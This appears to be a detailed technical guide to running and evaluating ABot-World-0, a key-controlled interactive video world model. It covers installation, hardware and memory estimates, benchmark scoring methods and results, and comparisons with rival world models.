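2. Create a separate Python environment with `conda create -n aworld python=3.12 -y`, so that the model's software doesn't conflict with other programs. Switch to it with `conda activate aworld`.
3. Install the supporting software with `pip install -r requirements.txt`.
4. Install Hugging Face's download tool with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub"`. Then fetch `acvlab/ABot-World-0-5B-LF` with the tool's `hf download` command, and use the `--local-dir` option to put the files in a folder of the same name inside `checkpoints`. ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for sharing models, also has it.
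5. Start the interface with `bash web_client/run.sh`. On a computer with several Nvidia cards, putting `CUDA_ID=0` in front of this command selects the first one.

The interface uses Gradio, a toolkit for building web pages that control Python programs, so the player sees the video in a browser while the model runs on the local graphics card.

The download contains five items:

| File or folder | Purpose |
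|---|---|
| `diffusion_pytorch_model.safetensors` | The student's transformer, which generates the latent frames |
| `models_t5_umt5-xxl-enc-bf16.pth` | The text encoder, which turns the scene description into numbers |
| `google/umt5-xxl/` | The tokenizer, which splits the description into pieces for the text encoder |
| `Wan2.2_VAE.pth` | The full VAE, which compresses pictures and can decode the video |
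| `taew2_2.pth` | The small, fast decoder |

The first file includes the results of distillation, so users don't have to download Wan2.2 and merge anything into it. The program finds the files through paths in `configs/default_config.yaml` and `configs/long_forcing_dmd.yaml`. Anyone who keeps the model on another disk has to change those paths.

Users can ignore the short Diffusers example at the top of the lab's download page. Its prompt describes a man playing a red electric guitar, and it includes no key presses. The same example appears on the page for YiYiXu's adaptation, so Hugging Face probably generates it automatically. Its comment about Apple devices isn't evidence that the model runs on a Mac.

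Older software can also fail on the RTX 5090. In *I Built a One-Click ComfyUI Setup for RTX 5090 on Windows*, GeneLab_999 describes three days of work to get a different image program running on this card. The program stopped with the error "sm_120 is not compatible" because the installed release of PyTorch, the library that runs the neural network, did not support the card's chip generation, sm_120. Someone who sees this error with ABot-World-0 needs a newer PyTorch build.

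### Choosing the picture, the text and the character

A session starts from an opening picture. The video is 1280×704 pixels, so you only need to crop 16 rows from a 1280×720 screenshot to use it as the opening picture.

The picture also largely determines the viewpoint, because the key signal doesn't specify it. For a first-person walk, the picture should show the scene from eye level with no character in it. For third person, it should show the character with some open ground ahead.

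The text describes the scene. One of the lab's day-long runs used a description that begins "Third-person dark fantasy gameplay scene of a white-haired hunter" and goes on to mention a rocky slope and stormy skies. It gives the viewpoint, style, character, place and weather, much like the captions in the training data. Those captions left out camera movement, so a phrase like "the camera turns left" is unlikely to help and may conflict with the keys you press.

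The example from YiYiXu has only the word "unknown" between two vertical bars in place of a description. This may be the marker for an unidentified game, since the lab started each game clip's caption with a marker for its game. The example suggests that the opening picture is enough to start a session, although a description guides the model once the original scenery is out of view.

For a third-person view, the user also supplies the five reference pictures of the character's head and figure. These should work best if they show unobstructed views, like those in the training data, and if the clothes match across all five and the opening picture. If the front view shows a red jacket and the back view a blue one, the model gets conflicting information and has no way to resolve it.

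### A sixteen-second walk

YiYiXu's example walks forward for eight chunks and then walks while turning right for another eight. With W alone and then W and L, this makes

$$16 \text{ chunks} \times 3 \text{ latent frames} \times 4 = 192 \text{ video frames}.$$

The example saves the video at 12 frames per second, so it lasts 16 seconds. At 16 frames per second, it would last 12 seconds. The lab's default FP8 version would take about 14.5 seconds to generate the video on an RTX 5090.

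The turn starts at frame 97, eight seconds into the video. In live play, the program has to read L before it starts generating the ninth chunk, so the player needs to press the key about seven seconds in. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the whole route would be about 22 metres, half of it straight and half curved. But the model determines how fast the character walks and turns, so the same keys can produce a different route if the opening picture changes.

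The example also fixes the random seed, a number that determines the noise the model starts from. With the same seed, inputs and keys, a second run on the same computer should give practically the same video. A user can then change one thing, such as the weather in the description, and see its effect.

### Playing in a browser

ABot-World Studio lets people try the model without buying a graphics card. TechNode's *Amap launches ABot World Studio for interactive video and 3D scene generation* (2026) reported in July that Amap had opened it for testing. ABot-World-0 is available through the Studio's interactive video option, while a different model builds the stored 3D scenes.

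A second hosted version, abot-world-interactive, is available as a Space, Hugging Face's term for a small hosted program. A team member lists it in a comment on the Hugging Face page for the technical report, *ABot-World-0*.

Hosted versions are less suitable for measurements. Sending key presses and video over the internet adds to the delay, and the operator can replace the model at any time. Users also have to upload their pictures, which may rule out private or unreleased material.

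### Controlling the model from Python

YiYiXu's adaptation for Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models, appeared in August. It suits developers who want to build the model into their own software and researchers who need to repeat exactly the same key presses.

The usual `pip install diffusers` is not enough to install it. YiYiXu's instructions require a development branch named `abot-world-modular`, which is a separate copy of the library's code. The adaptation uses Modular Diffusers, a system for assembling a program from replaceable parts, which became a stable feature in version 0.40.0 on 20 August. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) does not list ABot-World among the changes in version 0.41.0 or 0.42.0, both from October. Version 0.42.0 added SANA-WM, another model that accepts the same eight letters.

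On 27 October, the library's developers also released version 0.42.1 to fix a security flaw. The flaw let a downloaded model bypass `trust_remote_code`, the setting that controls whether a model may run its own code. Anyone using the August branch should check that it includes this fix, or load only models from people they trust.

The simplest way to use the adaptation is to write a list with one set of keys per chunk and receive the finished video at the end, as in the sixteen-second walk. A program can also receive each chunk's latent frames during the run, but it then has to decode them. For live control, a program can run the loop itself and set new keys between chunks.

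The diffusers developers made live control easier with a streaming version, which decodes each chunk as soon as it is finished. Instead of a list of keys, the user can supply a function, a small piece of code that returns the current keys. The program calls the function once per chunk and stops when it returns nothing. The function could read a keyboard or game controller, or let an AI agent choose the next move from the latest frames. It works only in streaming mode, and the program stops with an error if the user requests the whole video in one call, because the player would have to choose keys without seeing any frames.

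YiYiXu's example may not fit on an RTX 5090 as written, because the most similar version in the lab's measurements ran out of memory. It is better suited to a data-centre card with more memory. Modular Diffusers can keep idle parts in the computer's main memory, but this makes it somewhat slower.

### What goes wrong during play

The lab's default version leaves more than 10 GiB free on an RTX 5090, so the likely causes of an out-of-memory error are the full decoder, unrounded 16-bit weights or another program on the same card. The error usually comes early, because memory use stops rising once the KV cache is full. A run that has lasted a minute is unlikely to run out of memory just because it continues.

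With the default version, a delay of one to two seconds after a key press is normal. It helps to release W early and to hold L for at least a second when turning. Two other symptoms suggest a problem with the set-up:

- If the video pauses after every chunk, the card is generating frames more slowly than the interface plays them. A format with fewer bits or a lower playback rate should help.
- If the delay grows during the session, finished frames are probably piling up before they reach the screen. Restarting clears them, but a lasting fix requires a change to the interface.

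Changes in the character are harder to notice because they are gradual. The ABot-World Team describes how a character's appearance can drift while its movement stays correct, so a player who watches only the movement may miss it. Comparing the current frame with the reference pictures every few minutes makes the drift easier to see. If the face or clothes have changed, the player can start a new session from an earlier frame that still looks right. This clears the errors in the cache but keeps any in the saved frame.

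A place may look different when the player returns to it, and no setting corrects this limit of the model. It is more likely to look the same after a brief look away than after a walk round the block, because the cache may still hold frames of it. A player can save a frame of a favourite square and use it as the opening picture of a later session. The view will match, but the model will invent the surrounding streets again. The Studio's stored 3D scenes are a better choice for someone who needs a place to stay the same.

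### Other graphics cards

The lab has published measurements only for the RTX 5090, and *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* leaves support for a wider range of consumer hardware to future work. The paper's figures still allow a rough estimate for other cards.

Without Fast-RoPE, both the 16-bit version and the FP8 version need about 11 GiB of memory on top of their weights, for the cache, the decoder and intermediate results. MXFP4 weights take up about 2.5 GiB, so an MXFP4 version without Fast-RoPE should peak at nearly 14 GiB, though the lab has not measured this combination.

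The number format affects speed as well as memory. Nvidia's RTX 40 cards can calculate directly in FP8, and RTX 50 cards also support the MXFP formats. RTX 30 cards can't calculate directly in any of these formats. They can store weights in FP8 to save memory, but have to convert them back to 16 bits for each calculation, so the model runs little or no faster.

The estimates in this table assume that speed is proportional to the number of processing cores on the card. They ignore differences in clock speed and memory speed.

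| Card | Memory | Version most likely to work | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Default FP8 or MXFP4 | 13.3 or 15.8 (measured) |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | Default FP8 | About 10 (estimated) |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | MXFP4 without Fast-RoPE | About 7 (estimated) |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 16-bit | Below 5 (estimated) |

A card needs about 90 per cent of the RTX 5090's speed to run the default version smoothly at 12 frames per second, or 76 per cent with MXFP4. The RTX 4090 might come close, but the others would pause after every chunk. They could still produce video from a prepared list of key presses, where speed matters less.

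Cards with 8 or 12 GB are too small even with four-bit weights, because everything besides the weights still takes 11 GiB. *LingBot-World-v2 14B causal-fast*, a download page for a compressed version of a rival model, reports a test on an RTX 3070 with 8 GB. The model file is 11.7 GB, so the program keeps the weights in main memory and sends them to the card as needed. It does not run live; the user plans the camera's route in advance and waits for the video. To fit on a card that size, ABot-World-0 would also need a smaller cache or a lower resolution, and the lab has published no results for either.

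## Testing control, physics and memory

Two benchmarks have tested how well ABot-World-0 responds to key presses, handles solid objects and remembers places, with very different results. In July 2026, the model came close to the best closed rivals on WorldRoamBench, which Amap built with three universities. It came near the bottom on LongWM-Bench, a later benchmark with longer tasks. Both results depend heavily on how the testers ran the model or calculated the scores.

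### How WorldRoamBench checks the keys

Each WorldRoamBench case has a starting picture and a list of keys for every frame. Xu and colleagues give every model the same cases, convert the keys into the form of control it accepts, and score the resulting video. The paper also circulates as *WorldOdysseyBench* (2026). The first version, from 30 June, had about 600 cases, and the September revision has 1,006.

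The cases last from 10 to 60 seconds. In the June version, more than half had 300 to 400 frames, or 19 to 25 seconds at 16 frames per second, and only 29 had more than 500. The starting pictures show nature, cities and interiors. Xu and colleagues altered them with an image generator to make them less likely to be in a model's training data.

The benchmark scores control by comparing the keys in the list with keys inferred from the finished video. A program called ViPE estimates the camera's path, and a second program infers which keys would have caused the movement over each group of four frames, much as AMAP CV Lab labelled its internet video. Strict accuracy is the share of frames in which the inferred and listed keys match exactly. Partial accuracy is the share in which they have at least one key in common.

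Suppose a case has 192 frames. The player holds W for the first half, then W and L together. The model starts the turn late and stops walking too early:

| Frames | Keys in the list | Keys inferred from the video | Strict match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–96 | W | W | Yes | Yes |
| 97–120 | W and L | W | No | Yes |
| 121–168 | W and L | W and L | Yes | Yes |
| 169–192 | W and L | L | No | Yes |

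Strict accuracy is 144 out of 192 frames, or 75 per cent, while partial accuracy is 100 per cent. A wide gap between the two scores usually means a model carries out only half of a combined command.

The program tries three thresholds for what counts as movement and keeps the one that gives the best match, which slightly inflates every model's score. The scores also don't measure the delay a player notices, because a tester can give ABot-World-0 the whole list of keys in advance. Each key then takes effect in the right frame, even if a live player would have waited more than a second to see its effect.

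A separate trajectory score compares the shape of the whole path with an ideal path of the same length, so a model loses nothing by walking slowly. The score is

$$\text{TrajScore} = 1 - \frac{E_t + E_r}{2}$$

where $E_t$ is the average error in position as a share of the path's length, and $E_r$ is the average error in direction as a share of the total turning. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, had errors of 13.0 and 13.3 per cent in third person, which gives a score of 86.9 per cent.

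Errors can cancel out over a whole path, so a model that fails to respond to a key for a second and then turns too far may still end up in the right place. Alibaba's HappyOyster scored 91.6 per cent for trajectory in third person but 63.0 per cent for strict accuracy.

### How it scores physics and memory

The mechanics score covers five kinds of event:

- collisions, in which an object should react when something hits it
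- clipping, in which a character or camera passes through something solid
- deformation, such as tracks in a soft surface
- terrain, where feet should stay on slopes and stairs
- gravity, including falling and sinking

Qwen3-VL-PLUS, a vision-language model from Alibaba, judges the cases, most of them as pass or fail. A program first checks whether the video responds to the keys and drops the case if it doesn't. Otherwise, a character who never reached a wall would count as having been stopped by it.

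Xu and colleagues keep walls and ledges out of the test cases for control and memory. A model that correctly stopped at a wall would lose points for control because it no longer followed the path set by the key presses.

In a memory test, the keys send the player out and back, for example forward, left, right and backward. Earlier benchmarks compared pairs of frames, such as the tenth from the start with the tenth from the end. That fails when the model moves the player four metres out but only three back, because the two frames then show different places. WorldRoamBench instead finds the moment when the player turns back in the generated video. It reconstructs the scenery before and after that moment as two 3D point clouds, aligns them and counts the points that match.

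Suppose the first cloud has 10,000 points and 6,000 of them have a close neighbour in the second. The model has retained 60 per cent of what it showed. If the second cloud has 8,000 points and 2,000 have no neighbour in the first, 75 per cent of the scenery on the way back is genuine and the rest is invented. The scene score combines the two shares:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

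The method compares shapes, so it would detect a missing fountain but could miss a door that changes from red to blue. In third-person view, the memory score is the average of this scene score and a character score. Qwen3-VL-PLUS assigns the character score, from 1 to 10, based on how well the character keeps the same identity, build and appearance.

### The July scores

*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* compares ABot-World-0 with four rivals on selected parts of the benchmark. The lab's scale runs from 0 to 1, so its 0.527 for strict accuracy is 52.7 per cent. The other scores, also as percentages, are:

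| Model | Strict accuracy | Partial accuracy | Trajectory | Aesthetics | Image quality | Mechanics | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyOyster | 53.2 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 52.4 | 43.8 | 54.0 | 63.1 |
| ABot-World-0 | 52.7 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| Genie 3 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| LingBot-World | 32.4 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
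| HY-World 1.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 15.6 |

ABot-World-0 is second in five columns and third in mechanics and memory. It trails HappyOyster by half a percentage point in strict accuracy, but the lab gives no margin of error, so the two are effectively tied. Its memory score is more than ten points below those of HappyOyster and Genie 3. It has 5 billion parameters, fewer than the two open rivals, LingBot-World (14 billion) and HY-World 1.5 (8.3 billion).

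The lab left out the benchmark's drift scores, which measure how far quality falls from the best tenth of a video to the worst. They would have been useful alongside the lab's own 60-second comparison of LongForcing, because they apply the same measure to rival models.

### Why the rivals score so low

The two open rivals, LingBot-World and HY-World 1.5, score far higher in the benchmark's own results than in the lab's July table. In the September version, LingBot-World has a strict accuracy of 91.2 per cent in first person, compared with 32.4 per cent in the lab's table. HY-World 1.5 has 83.2 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent.

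The rivals' first-person scores were already 88.3 and 89.8 per cent in the June version, so they did not improve that much over the summer. The July figures are low because they measure something else. The lab does not explain what, but readers can work it out from the June paper. Every rival score in the July table equals the model's June third-person score multiplied by its control rate, which is the share of third-person cases in which the character stays visible and the character or camera responds sensibly to the keys.

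| Model | First-person strict accuracy, June | Third-person strict accuracy, June | Control rate | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyOyster | 79.6 | 63.0 | 84.4 | 53.2 |
| Genie 3 | 75.2 | 60.8 | 77.4 | 47.0 |
| LingBot-World | 88.3 | 70.7 | 45.8 | 32.4 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 89.8 | 77.3 | 21.2 | 16.4 |

The same calculation reproduces all 28 of the rival models' scores, including those for aesthetics and memory, so the match is not a coincidence. It almost reverses the ranking. HY-World 1.5 follows the keys most accurately of the four models when it produces a controllable character, but it produces one in only about a fifth of cases. Xu and colleagues found that it does so mainly in scenes that resemble particular styles of game.

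Multiplying by the control rate is defensible, because a player who wants a third-person game gets little from a model that loses the character four times out of five. But Xu and colleagues apply the control rate only to the overall score and report the separate scores without it. In the July table, by contrast, readers can't tell whether a low score for image quality means poor pictures or good pictures with no controllable character.

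The lab gives no control rate for ABot-World-0. If it treated its own model like the others, the table still sets a lower limit. Partial accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent before the multiplication, so a result of 72.9 means that the control rate was at least 72.9 per cent. Dividing the July scores by possible control rates gives the range in which the unadjusted scores must lie:

| Score | Control rate 100% | Control rate 80% | Control rate 73% | The four rivals, unadjusted |
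|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 52.7 | 65.8 | 72 | 60.8–77.3 |
| Trajectory | 67.5 | 84.4 | 93 | 86.9–94.9 |
| Mechanics | 52.2 | 65.3 | 72 | 52.5–70.5 |
| Memory | 50.4 | 63.0 | 69 | 65.7–78.5 |

A rate of around 80 per cent is a reasonable guess, because it would put the model's aesthetic score close to those of its rivals, which differ little from one another. At that rate, ABot-World-0 would rank in the middle for strict accuracy and mechanics, and last for trajectory and memory. Its strong July ranking would come mostly from keeping a controllable character in far more scenes than the two open rivals do, rather than from the precise control that the table seems to show. That is still a real achievement for a small model, and it is consistent with the lab's large collection of third-person game footage.

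If the lab did not multiply its own scores by a control rate, the column for 100 per cent shows the true values. The July table would then unfairly favour ABot-World-0, because only its rivals would have lost points for uncontrollable cases.

ABot-World-0 scores poorly on memory either way. Genie 3, HappyOyster and HY-World 1.5 all have unadjusted scores above 73 per cent, which ABot-World-0 cannot have reached. The memory score also combines places with characters. The lab does not give separate scores or say whether the model had its reference pictures during the test, so a high score for characters could be masking a weaker memory for places.

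The benchmark's main results include no first-person score for ABot-World-0, although first-person walks are one of the model's two main uses. The July figures cover only third person, and the September version's main table has no row for the model. The July comparison also leaves out six open models that Xu and colleagues tested only in first person. One of them, Matrix-Game 3.0, has 5 billion parameters, as ABot-World-0 does, and reached a strict accuracy of 83.7 per cent in June.

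Ten of the benchmark's fifteen authors also belong to the ABot-World Team. They published the formulas and the rivals' scores three weeks before the technical report, which limits how far they could have adjusted the test to suit the result. But they knew how the benchmark is scored while they were developing the model, and the lab chose which scores to show. Scores from people unconnected to the model would be stronger evidence.

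### LongWM-Bench: tasks of up to three minutes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 interactive world models in *LongWM-Bench*, using 300 tasks of 60 to 180 seconds. They work at Nanjing University, Alibaba's ATH unit, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Tasks average about 41 separate commands, and more than a third of them combine several keys. Half the tasks test control, and the other half send the player away from a place and back, often several times.

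For memory, a network called DINOv2 turns each view of a place into a list of numbers that describes its content. The main score compares every return with the first view:

$$G = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s(z_0, z_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $z_0$ describes the first view, $z_k$ the view on return $k$, $s$ their similarity from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ the time since the first view, so later returns count for more. If a player returns after 20 seconds with a similarity of 0.8 and again after 80 seconds with a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.40, while a plain average would be 0.55. A second score compares each return with the one before it.

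For physics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rates every item on a checklist written for each scene from 1 to 5. Physical causality covers matters such as whether boulders rest on the ground and walkers' feet touch the paving. Content causality covers whether one thing in the scene has the right effect on another, such as a lamp on its reflection in a polished floor. Evolution covers whether a process keeps going, such as whether a waterfall is still flowing after a minute.

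The control test also uses a camera path from ViPE, but its standard is looser than WorldRoamBench's. A movement counts as correct if its direction is within 60 degrees of the command. Pressing W and D together should move the camera diagonally, but a model that only moves forward still passes because it is 45 degrees off. A turn counts as correct if it goes the right way and covers at least four degrees.

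ABot-World did poorly on almost everything:

| Measure | ABot-World | Best model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 50.3 | 68.6 | 12th of 12 |
| Similarity to the first view on return | 34.6 | 79.8 | 10th of 11 |
| Similarity to the previous return | 41.3 | 86.8 | 10th of 11 |
| Physical causality | 17.4 | 67.4 | 10th of 12 |
| Content causality | 11.2 | 60.8 | 10th of 12 |
| Evolution | 4.1 | 35.7 | 10th of 12 |
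| Translation (moving the right way) | 60.4 | 94.3 | 8th of 11 |
| Rotation (turning the right way) | 81.7 | 95.9 | 8th of 11 |

If the lowest rating counts as 0 and the highest as 100, a physical causality score of 17.4 means an average rating of about 1.7 out of 5. HappyOyster, which barely beat ABot-World-0 on strict accuracy in the July table, leads it here by 19 points in translation and 12 in rotation.

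The automatic scores match human judgement well. Three people rated videos from the ten open models, including ABot-World, on 40 of the tasks. On every measure, their ranking of the models had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the automatic ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The videos themselves must therefore have been poor, which leaves open how Wang and colleagues produced them.

### Which ABot-World did they test?

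Wang and colleagues list ABot-World as having 0.5 billion parameters and ran it at 832×480 pixels and 12 frames per second. The model that AMAP CV Lab released in July has 5 billion parameters and generates 1280×704 pixels, and the lab's download page has no mention of a smaller version. Wang and colleagues cite the July technical report but do not name the file they used, so it is unclear which model they tested.

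The most likely explanation is a misprint, because the released file is called ABot-World-0-5B-LF and "0-5B" is easy to read as "0.5B". The other settings also fit the released model. The tested version took eight keys and generated video in blocks of about one second, the length of a 12-frame chunk at 12 frames per second. However, one of the units behind LongWM-Bench belongs to Alibaba and might have had access to an unpublished smaller model.

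Even if the test used the released model, the set-up put it at a disadvantage. At 832×480, the network has 390 tokens to represent the detail in each latent frame, instead of the usual 880. The lab has published no results at that size, and models often do worse at resolutions their developers did not prepare them for. This could be much of the reason it came last for picture quality.

The timing may matter more. Commands in LongWM-Bench come in steps of half a second, but ABot-World generates about a second of video at a time. Wang and colleagues gave every half-second step a full block, then sped up the finished video to the required length. For a two-minute task, the model generated about four minutes of video, which they compressed into two. This affects several scores:

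- Errors had about twice as long to accumulate.
- A place that was out of view for 20 seconds in the task was out of view for about 40 seconds of generated video, so its frames were more likely to have left the KV cache.
- Water, smoke and pedestrians moved at double speed in the video that the judge saw, which can make correct motion look wrong.
- Turns had twice as long to reach the four-degree minimum, which probably helped the rotation score.

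Another weakness of the memory score is that it is low both when a model forgets the scene and when the player never gets back to the right spot. This matters for ABot-World, which moved in the wrong direction in about 40 per cent of commands. Wang and colleagues tested for this by keeping only the returns in which the camera had actually left and come back, but their detailed check covered four other models and not ABot-World.

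LongWM-Bench tested the model at unusual settings, and it is uncertain which version it used. Its scores therefore don't show how the July release performs at its normal size and speed, and they can't support a precise ranking against rivals that ran closer to their normal settings. The weak memory scores agree with the July table and with the model's design, which keeps no record of places once they have left the cache. Neither supports the very low physics scores, which would need to be confirmed by a repeat test at 1280×704 pixels without the speed-up.

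### Pushed boxes, footprints and walls

The lab also shows selected examples. In one group, both the scene and the character are of a kind that the lab says was absent from training, and the character still moves according to the keys. Another group shows physical effects:

- A person pushes a cardboard box away by walking into it.
- Footsteps disturb the surface of water.
- A walker leaves footprints that remain in the snow.
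- A wall stops a first-person walk.
- A character bumps into a railing without passing through it.

The W key means "forward" whether the way is clear or blocked, so the model must have learned these effects from video. The wall is the clearest evidence, because the correct result there is not to move forward even though W is pressed.

The ABot-World Team does not say how many attempts it made or how it chose the examples it shows, so they prove that a result is possible but not how often it occurs. Even if the team had picked five attempts at random and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

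The July mechanics score gives a better idea of the failure rate. Across the possible control rates, the model failed in 28 to 48 per cent of the cases in which the character was controllable, so players will probably walk through walls occasionally.

The footprints in the snow are also limited evidence of memory, because the model can continue them from recent frames while they are in view or were a moment ago. To test whether the model keeps them for longer, someone would have to walk out of sight of them, wait until the frames that show them have left the cache, and come back.

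### A short test for users

Anyone with access to the model can check these abilities in under an hour. The adaptation by YiYiXu is the most convenient tool because it can repeat a prepared list of keys exactly. Each of the first three tests should use at least five random seeds, since a single success or failure may be luck.

1. **Turn away and back.** Choose a starting picture with an unmistakable object, such as a fountain or a yellow door. Hold L for four chunks, press nothing for two, then hold J for four. Compare the object with the starting picture. Next, lengthen the pause to 10, 30 and 60 chunks. The pause at which the object first changes shape or disappears gives a rough idea of how long the model's memory lasts. For comparison, run the same number of chunks without touching any key. If the object changes there too, the cause is drift and not forgetting.

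2. **Walk into a wall.** Start a few steps from a plain wall and hold W for ten chunks. The view should come close and stop. Common failures are passing through the wall, or a wall that keeps retreating or turns into a doorway. Then hold S, which should move the view back. Repeat the walk in an open field, because a model that also stops there has merely frozen. For a third-person test, use a fence and watch whether the legs go through it.

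3. **Switch keys quickly.** In an open space, alternate L and J for 12 chunks, one chunk each, then do the same with W held down throughout. Count the chunks in which the model did exactly what the keys asked. Nine out of 12 would be a strict accuracy of 75 per cent. If the score drops sharply once W is held, the model has trouble with combined commands.

A prepared list can't show the delay in live play. A tester can measure it by filming the keyboard and screen together with a phone at 60 frames per second, then counting the frames between pressing L and the first sign of a turn. The lab's figure of 1.2 seconds is 72 frames. Ten presses at irregular times are better than one, because the delay varies with when the key is pressed.

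## Choosing between ABot-World-0 and other interactive world models

Interactive world models differ first in where they run. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, and HappyOyster, from Alibaba, run only on their owners' servers, so users don't need a graphics card but can't download the weights. Users can download the weights of the other models in this table. Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company, released LingBot-World 2.0 on 9 July 2026, the same day as ABot-World-0. Skywork made Matrix-Game 3.0, NVIDIA made Lyra 2.0, and another team at Amap made DreamX-World. Echo-WM and Alaya-EVOKE followed in August.

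| Model | Access | Parameters | Hardware for live play | Picture | Frames per second | Control | Longest run shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-World-0 | Open, commercial use allowed | 5 billion | One RTX 5090 | 1280×704 | 13–16 | Keys | 24 hours |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | Open, non-commercial; also hosted | 14 billion | Several data-centre cards | 832×480, enlarged to 720p | 16, raised to 60 | Camera path and text | Over 1 hour |
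| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Open | 5 billion | More than one H20 | 1280×704 | 17 | Keys and camera path | 3 minutes |
| DreamX-World | Open | 5 billion | – | 1280×704 | 16 | Camera path | 3 minutes |
| Lyra 2.0 | Open | 14 billion | More than one H20 | 832×480 | 16 | Camera path | 3 minutes |
| Echo-WM | Open | 19 billion | – | 1280×704 | 24 | Camera path | 3 minutes |
| Alaya-EVOKE | Open | 14 billion | – | 640×384 | 24 | Camera path | 3 minutes |
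| Genie 3 | Hosted | Undisclosed | None | 1280×704 | 20 | Keys | 1 minute |
| HappyOyster | Hosted | Undisclosed | None | 1296×720 | 24 | Keys | 3 minutes |

Most of the other models' resolutions and frame rates come from Xu and colleagues. The figures for DreamX-World, Echo-WM and Alaya-EVOKE describe the videos that Wang and colleagues tested. The longest task in their benchmark is three minutes, so models listed at three minutes may be able to run longer. The one-minute limit for Genie 3 is the maximum in Google's official web interface.

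### What hardware the frame rates need

LingBot-World 2.0 has the highest advertised rate, 720p at 60 frames per second. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on several graphics cards at once and uses a second network to enlarge the decoded frames and insert new ones between them. If the main model generates its usual 16 frames per second, nearly three in four of the frames on screen are inserted. The inserted frames make motion smoother but don't make the model respond sooner to a key press.

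Users can't reproduce this system from the download. The model's download page, Robbyant's *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), gives a command for running the model on eight cards at 832×480 and says the company does not plan to release its deployment code. The page points users to two other projects for running it live. Gao and colleagues also offer a 1.3-billion-parameter version for a single card but report no frame rate for it.

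The first LingBot-World had similar hardware demands. Robbyant states that it needs enterprise-grade cards, and NVIDIA's *LingBot-World* reports timings on four cards. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) reports a delay for the model of under one second at 16 frames per second, slightly shorter than ABot-World-0's 1.2 seconds.

Xu and colleagues compare open models more fairly, because they timed each on a single Nvidia H20, a data-centre card. The last column is the number of frames in a chunk divided by the playback rate.

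| Model | Frames per second on one H20 | Playback rate | Share of live speed | Length of a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 6.3 | 12 | 52% | 1.0 s |
| Yume 1.5 | 6.5 | 16 | 41% | 2.0 s |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 5.3 | 17 | 31% | 2.4 s |
| Lyra 2.0 | 2.3 | 16 | 14% | 5.0 s |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 1.75 | 16 | 11% | 1.0 s |
| HY-World 1.5 | 1.3 | 24 | 5% | 0.7 s |

None of the open models in the test ran live on this card. LingBot-World 2.0 ran at 1.75 frames per second, so it would need ten H20s to reach 16 frames per second, even if the work divided perfectly among them.

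Chunk length affects delay no matter how fast the hardware is. If a model reads the controls once per chunk, a key press has to wait for the next chunk to start, which can take up to five seconds in Lyra 2.0 and up to one second in ABot-World-0 at 12 frames per second.

These speeds do not show that ABot-World-0, at 13 to 16 frames per second, is several times faster than its rivals, because the hardware and software differ. The H20 has more and faster memory than the RTX 5090 but less computing power, and Xu and colleagues did not time ABot-World-0 on the H20. The rivals might also gain as much speed as ABot-World-0 did from lower-precision numbers and faster position encoding. A fair test would run all the models on the same card, each with its best available software.

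### Camera paths and return visits

Models that follow a camera path need a program to convert the player's key presses into a path first. Some of these models are much better than ABot-World-0 at keeping a place looking the same when the player returns to it. On LongWM-Bench, where 100 would mean that a place looks identical on return, Lyra 2.0 scored 79.8 and DreamX-World scored 68.9. ABot-World scored 34.6, but it was tested at settings that put it at a disadvantage.

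A camera path alone is not enough, since LingBot-World 2.0 also follows one and scored 46.4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that once a place has left their model's context, the model tends to generate it anew when the user returns. Matrix-Game 3.0 receives positions and has a long-term memory mechanism but scored only 39.4. It scored higher in WorldRoamBench's shorter first-person tests, at 55.8, but Lyra 2.0 scored 66.5 there.

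A model can also score well on memory because its camera barely moves. A fountain is easy to preserve if the camera never turns away from it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 79.3 for return visits in LongWM-Bench but turned the right way in only 24 per cent of commands. When Wang and colleagues counted only genuine returns, Lyra 2.0 still ranked first of the four models they checked, so its score reflects real memory.

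However, Lyra 2.0 is very slow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it took an average of 6,446 seconds (1 hour 47 minutes) per task, compared with 769 seconds for DreamX-World and 191 for ABot-World. They don't name the hardware, so these times are only a rough guide, but Lyra 2.0 is better suited to routes planned in advance than to live play.

DreamX-World is the closest alternative to ABot-World-0. It has the same number of parameters and resolution, and in LongWM-Bench it moved the right way in 94 per cent of commands and turned the right way in 90 per cent. But its controls move only the camera, while ABot-World-0 lets users steer a visible person with the keys. It is also unclear what DreamX-World needs for live play. An early project page, *DreamX-World*, lists a real-time version as planned, and Gao and colleagues later classed the model as real-time without naming any hardware.

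### Casual exploration

*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* presents ABot-World-0 as a step towards local simulators that people can explore continuously. The lab's long runs and the third-person benchmark scores support this use better than any other. For this use, the choice should depend on cost and delay, because a casual player can accept a street that changes but will soon tire of slow controls.

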